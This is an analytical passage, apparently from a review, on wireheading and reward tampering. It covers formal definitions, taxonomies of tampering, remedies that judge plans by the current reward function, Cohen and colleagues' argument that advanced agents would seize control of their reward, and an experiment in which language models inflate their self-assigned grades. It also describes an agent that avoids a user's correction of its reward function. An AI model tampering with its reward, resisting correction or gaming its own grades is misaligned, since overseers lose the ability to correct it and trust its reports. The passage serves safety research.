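Majha and colleagues wanted a definition of wireheading that would cover any model of intelligence, any degree of embedding and any environment. They based it on the agent's policy instead of its reward function, because the agent's behavior is what ultimately matters. Let $q$ be the program that specifies an environment, and $\Pi(q)$ the set of all possible policies in it.

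1. An agent is **dualistic** if no causal arrow runs from its action $a_t$ to any node except the state $s_t$. Its set of policies is $\Pi_D(q)$.
2. An agent is **partially embedded** if it is not dualistic. Its set of policies is $\Pi_P(q)$.
3. An environment $q$ is **non-simple** if $\Pi(q) \neq \Pi_D(q)$ and $\Pi(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$.
4. A partially embedded agent is **wirehead-vulnerable** if $\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$ for each non-simple environment $q$.
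5. A partially embedded agent is **strongly wirehead-vulnerable** if $\Pi_D(q) \cap \Pi_P(q) = \varnothing$ for each non-simple environment $q$.

The fourth definition is meant to cover agents that may sometimes wirehead, so the two sets of policies can overlap. The fifth is for agents that always wirehead, so the sets don't overlap. Majha and colleagues say they don't know how to tell the two classes of agents apart reliably.

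The first definition has the same problem with the blue tile. The robot is partially embedded if the diagram shows the tile acting on the reward signal. If the diagram instead treats the tile as part of the state, the same robot with the same code is dualistic and can't be wirehead-vulnerable.

### Policies available and policies chosen

The paper doesn't specify whether $\Pi_D(q)$ and $\Pi_P(q)$ contain the policies an agent could follow or the ones it would choose, and the formal definitions work badly on either reading.

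The gridworld robot has the same five actions whether or not the blue tile works, so every policy is available in both cases and $\Pi_D(q) = \Pi_P(q) = \Pi(q)$. If this holds in every environment, no environment is non-simple. Definitions 4 and 5 include a requirement that applies to each non-simple environment, so every partially embedded agent would then meet it automatically, including one that never tampers. Giving the embedded agent extra actions, such as writing to its own memory, doesn't make the environment non-simple if the agent can still do everything else, because its available policies are then all the possible ones and $\Pi_P(q) = \Pi(q)$.

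The paper's abstract suggests the other reading, since it describes embedded agents that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic ones. On that reading, Definition 3 sensibly excludes worlds where every action always earns zero. In such a world, an agent that maximises reward could choose any policy, so comparing choices would reveal nothing.

But on this reading the word "each" makes Definition 4 too strict. In the earlier example, the robot with a horizon of 8 ignores the blue tile when it is four steps away, and behaves exactly like a dualistic robot for which the tile does nothing. When the tile is two steps away, the robot tampers, because tampering earns 6 and honest work earns 4.8. If policies are judged by the behaviour they produce, the first case is enough to show that the robot isn't wirehead-vulnerable under Definition 4, even though it tampers in the second.

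A longer horizon wouldn't solve this, because the tile could always be further away. No planner with a finite horizon would meet the definition, so none of the robots in the paper's experiments would. Replacing "each" with "some" in Definition 4 would fix this particular problem, since one environment in which the robot's choices differ would then be enough.

Definition 5 has a different problem. Suppose the blue tile lies across the only corridor to the dispenser. A dualistic robot walks over the tile, which does nothing to it. A partially embedded robot also walks onto the tile, but after that every action gives it the maximum reward, so continuing to the dispenser is as good as any other choice. Going to the dispenser is therefore in both robots' sets of optimal policies. Because the sets overlap, the second robot isn't strongly wirehead-vulnerable, even though it tampers every time. The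 example also contradicts the paper's remark that an agent acting on its own parts necessarily has a different policy from a dualistic agent.

The definitions also need to specify which dualistic agent to use for the comparison, because two robots with horizons of 8 and 12 may behave differently for reasons unrelated to tampering. The natural choice is a copy with the same beliefs, reward function and horizon, but without the red arrows, though this choice appears nowhere in the paper.

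### Helpful self-correction

Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may wrongly count an agent as wireheading when it is correcting a human mistake, for example by repairing a reward function that its designer got wrong.

They reply that an agent with a wrong reward function would have little reason to repair it unless a human were involved, and their set-up has no human after launch. Leike and colleagues had similarly argued that an agent has an incentive to become more robust, because it would probably earn more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

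The reply doesn't cover every case. Majha and colleagues find it easier to imagine an agent improving its observation function, which would help it gather information and form accurate beliefs. They see a trade-off for the designer, because allowing such changes makes the agent less predictable but forbidding them limits how far it can improve itself.

A cleaning robot that upgrades its camera software to find more dirt would behave differently from a dualistic copy that couldn't, so the upgrade would count as a sign of wireheading under the formal definitions. It would not count under the informal definition at the start of the paper, which also requires that the agent fail to achieve the designer's goal. The formal version omits this condition and compares only sets of policies. Everitt and colleagues keep the condition in their 2017 model by measuring regret, the true reward an agent loses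 compared with the best policy for its environment. A camera upgrade that leads to a cleaner floor lowers the robot's regret, while writing a top score into memory and leaving the floor dirty raises it.

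## Later classifications and tests on language models, 2019 to 2026

Majha and colleagues also conjectured that wireheading and specification gaming are the only possible types of misalignment between an agent's goals and its designer's. In specification gaming, an agent exploits flaws in its reward function without altering the function itself. Their example is an AI system that learned to circle one spot in a boat-racing game, collecting the same reward repeatedly and never reaching the finish line.

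### Whether there are only two types of misalignment

In both types, the agent earns high reward without doing the job. But an agent can also fail while earning very little reward. For example, a designer might train a cleaning robot in an office where dirt collects only on the blue carpets, using a reward function that correctly scores clean floors. The robot may learn to seek out blue carpets. If it does, then in a building where the dirt is on the tiles, it will vacuum clean blue carpets for almost no reward. This failure fits neither type, because the reward function was correct and the robot didn't tamper with anything.

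Hubinger and colleagues described a general version of this problem in June 2019, the same month as the preprint. According to Everitt and colleagues, that work considers a trained model that is itself an optimiser, and separates the alignment of the training process from the alignment of the resulting model. Everitt and colleagues say their own analysis of tampering concerns only the alignment of the training process. Majha and colleagues state the conjecture without this restriction, applying it to "all misalignment problems".

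The body of their paper contains a narrower version of the conjecture that is easier to defend. It divides the problem in two only for a preprogrammed reward function, and its starting point, AIXI, also has no goal apart from reward. Such an agent might earn nearly the maximum reward and still leave its designer unhappy. If the reward process is working as designed, the function must be rewarding something the designer didn't want, which is specification gaming. If the agent did something that stopped the process from working as designed, it has tampered with the process. The conjecture is therefore true of these agents, though almost by definition.

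Even then, someone has to decide where the reward process ends and the rest of the world begins. Stuart Armstrong's example, which the Alignment Newsletter summarised in late 2019, is a weather-controlling AI that must raise air pressure as measured by the world's barometers. Building a tiny pressurised dome around each barometer looks like wireheading, but building a single dome around the whole Earth looks like a reasonable way to satisfy the reward function, and no obvious dome size separates the two. Armstrong suggested defining wireheading as specification gaming that focuses on a narrow measurement channel, though what counts as narrow is still a matter of judgement.

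Rohin Shah, commenting in the same issue, called wireheading "a fuzzy subset of specification gaming" and gave this as one reason the newsletter rarely discussed it. Shah would have been surprised if a method solved all of wireheading but not specification gaming, because nothing seemed to distinguish the two. Shah made an exception for specific kinds of wireheading that were clearly distinct, such as reward tampering, but did not expect these to be the main sources of risk.

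The exception matters for the 2019 taxonomy because it covers arrows 1 and 2. If a remedy works for those arrows but not for badly written reward functions, an engineer has a reason to treat the two problems separately, even if one is technically a subset of the other.

### The six arrows in two later schemes

Everitt and colleagues divided reward tampering into two kinds in a paper first released in August 2019 and revised in 2021. Reward function tampering is improper influence on the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the human feedback that trains it. Input tampering is improper influence on the information the program receives about the world.

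Leo Gao's post *clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes specification gaming, tampering with the reward function's inputs, tampering with the function itself, and wireheading. Gao uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal that goes into the learning algorithm, for example by setting the register that holds the reward.

| Arrow | Part attacked | Everitt and colleagues | *clarifying wireheading terminology* |
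|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward signal | Reward function tampering (output) | Wireheading |
| 2 | Reward function | Reward function tampering (code) | Reward function tampering |
| 3 | Observation | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| 4 | Observation function | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| 5 | Belief | Closest to input tampering | Closest to input tampering |
| 6 | Belief update function | Closest to input tampering; discussed as a change to the agent's predictive model | Closest to input tampering |

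The entries for arrows 5 and 6 are approximate because neither scheme has a category for beliefs. These arrows fit under input tampering only when the reward function takes the agent's belief as its input, as in the fourth diagram of the 2019 paper.

Both schemes drop the distinction between faking an observation and rewriting the rule that produces observations. Gao still separates faking a reward from rewriting the rule that produces rewards, but Everitt and colleagues merge these too. Their coarser grouping is practical because the failures they group together mostly have the same remedy.

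Gao's post also disagrees with the description of wireheading by Majha and colleagues as the kind of misalignment that depends on the agent being embedded. Gao thinks this is true only of tampering with the reward function or the reward signal. In Gao's view, input tampering can arise wherever the reward function is based on incomplete information about the world, including in many settings where the agent is not embedded. For example, a video-game character may be able to throw a blanket over a mess, just as a robot may be able to cover its lens, even though the player controlling the character is outside the game.

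Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a type of specification gaming in which a doctored input makes the reward function return the wrong reward. Under that definition, arrows 3 and 4 belong to both of the conjecture's types, wireheading and specification gaming. The distinction between the two holds best for arrows 1 and 2.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

For arrow 2, Everitt and colleagues develop the remedy from the 2018 report, in which the agent grades possible futures with its current reward function. Let $k$ be the present time step. An ordinary reinforcement learner scores a plan with whatever reward function is in place at each later step:

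$$\sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t)$$

The remedy replaces this with

$$\sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization. They say Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it, in a 2007 design for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

For example, a cleaning robot might plan ten steps ahead and get a reward of 1 for each step on which the floor is clean. Cleaning the floor takes four steps and leaves six steps of clean floor. Rewriting the reward function takes one step and leaves nine steps that each give a reward of 1, though the floor stays dirty. An ordinary learner compares 6 with 9 and rewrites the function. A robot that judges future steps by its current reward function compares 6 with 0, because that function gives nothing for a dirty floor, so it starts cleaning. This robot also gains nothing by writing a high number into the reward signal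 (arrow 1).

The problem is more complicated if the reward function changes anyway. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent walks over the tile where the user is standing. On other tiles, the agent can switch the value of rocks or diamonds itself.

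An ordinary learner that plays optimally makes both objects valuable and collects both. A second agent judges plans by its current reward function and foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A third agent also uses its current reward function but plans as if that function would govern all its future choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

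The choice between the last two designs depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to correct it. The second agent protects its reward function from both damage and correction. For the third agent to be indifferent, Everitt and colleagues must assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not its own contents. The first assumption could fail if other agents could read the reward function, because an agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.

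For arrows 3 and 4, which this remedy does not cover, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's belief-based rewards and apply the same idea again. The agent forecasts its future beliefs with its current predictive model and ignores any effect that changing the model would have on its later choices. It then has no reason to alter the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model influences the world only through the agent's actions. Judging plans by the current model, as the agents in Hibbard's examples do, is a good answer to the 2019 paper's argument about arrows 5 and 6.

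One commenter under Gao's post concluded that model-based planning solves every kind of tampering on Gao's list. Another objected that a current value function may itself favour tampering. A value function built from a language model, for instance, might give a high score to a plan described as typing a command and then feeling amazingly good. The objection is right about learned value functions, and it shows a limit of the remedy. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function. Their remedy for tampering therefore works without solving specification gaming, which supports treating the two as separate problems, at least for arrows 1 and 2.

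### Agents that cannot tell what their reward means

The 2019 diagrams show a reward process as its designer understands it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) start from what the agent could learn about that process. Suppose people send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that something is. It could conclude that the reward follows from the state of the world, or that sending the reward is itself what satisfies people. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second.

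An agent that considers both explanations plausible has a reason to test them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent whose camera has to detect a human smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera and see whether the reward arrives. If so, it has learned that controlling the sensor is enough. This is arrow 3 in the 2019 taxonomy, but the agent finds the shortcut by reasoning about where its reward comes from, whereas the gridworld robot's planner already modelled the effect of the blue tile.

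Cohen and colleagues also expect a different outcome. The gridworld robot's reward is guaranteed once it has stepped on the blue tile, but a real agent could never be quite so sure. In their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they name asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as threats to the camera, and point out that more energy can always reduce the risk further. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

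How strong this motive is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a tampered sensor pays 1 per step and has a probability $p$ of failing after each step. Without discounting, the expected total is $1/p$, so cutting $p$ from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles it from 1,000 to 2,000. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the same improvement raises the total only from about 9.91 to 9.96, so a short-sighted agent would have little reason to defend its camera. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as one way to avoid the problem, but they have concerns about it and the other approaches they consider.

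Their argument rests on six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. Critics replied that a trained agent may never think about the origin of its reward, because it may not be trying to get reward. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen grants that an agent could become superhuman at chess just by trying to win. But he argues that an agent repeatedly given new video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what raises its score and then do it. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it in other settings and find that it works there too.

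The video-game example shows that some tasks require an agent to model where its score comes from. The claim that the agent will extend this from the game's score to its own sensors is a prediction about how a learned strategy will generalise. An agent defined by AIXI's equations does so automatically, but a trained model might not, for the same reason that it might learn to care about blue carpets.

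### Language models that grade themselves

Some methods of training language models use the model's own judgement of its work, so the model may be able to influence its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting of Ateneo de Manila University tested what happens when a model has complete control over its reward. They cite the 2019 paper among earlier work, remarking that researchers have discussed wireheading extensively in theory but that empirical demonstrations remain limited. They don't mention that paper's gridworld experiments.

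Their theoretical result, Lemma 1, concerns an agent whose reward depends on observations and lies between 0 and 1. It assumes that some manipulating action always produces an expected reward of 1, that this action is available in every state, and that honest actions never earn more than some figure $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. Manipulating at every step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that works honestly for one step and does the best it can afterwards gets at most

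$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount factor. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 0.2 for honest work, constant manipulation has a return of 10, while taking one honest step first reduces the return to at most 9.2.

The proof is short because it assumes that the agent loses nothing by manipulating, always succeeds, and does not have to travel to a blue tile first. These assumptions are close to the unstated ones behind the solid arrows in the 2019 diagrams. Africa and Ting restate them for their experiment as three conditions: the agent can influence the measurement of reward, it keeps that influence from round to round, and manipulation yields strictly more reward than honest work for a sustained period.

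They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training method, REINFORCE, makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a higher reward than the model's recent average.

In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The "Honest" and "Selfgrade" conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade determined the reward.

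The largest effect was in summarization. With self-grading, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measure as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries when grades determined the reward and about 0.55 when they did not. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 with self-grading and close to zero or negative without it.

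The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary that uses different words can therefore score far below 1. If accuracy in the "Honest" condition was near the control figure of 0.20, the average grade was about 0.75, which might be fair for a decent summary. On the same assumption, about 0.15 of the extra inflation under self-grading came from worse summaries and about 0.22 from higher grades.

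Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks because the expected reward from honest work is lower. The measure also explains some of the pattern, because grade inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that gets 80% of film reviews right can't show inflation above 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

The comparison between conditions is still good evidence that tying reward to grades raises the grades. It is weaker evidence about whether models choose manipulation over honest work, because under self-grading a better summary received no more reward unless the model also gave it a higher grade. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, and Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as additive sources of reward. But correct answers were not a separate source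 of reward in this condition, so Mistral may have just retained an ability it had before training.

Self-grading most resembles arrow 1 of the six, because the number the model writes becomes its reward signal. Africa and Ting describe it as control over an observation, which would make it arrow 3. The two descriptions are equivalent here because the reward function just copies the grade. Arrow 5 fits less well, because a model can give its summary a high grade without believing that the summary is good.

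It could also be called specification gaming. The experimenters let the model write its own reward, so it didn't have to break into anything, and their reward rule worked as programmed. Whether the inflated grade counts as tampering depends on whether an honest grade was part of the intended reward process, which is a judgement like the one about the size of the dome around a barometer. Africa and Ting avoid the choice by treating wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, much as Shah did.

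Judging plans by the current reward function would not have helped in this experiment, because that function already rewarded high grades. The remedy was to remove the grade from the reward. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades did not affect its training reward. Their experiment did not test for this.
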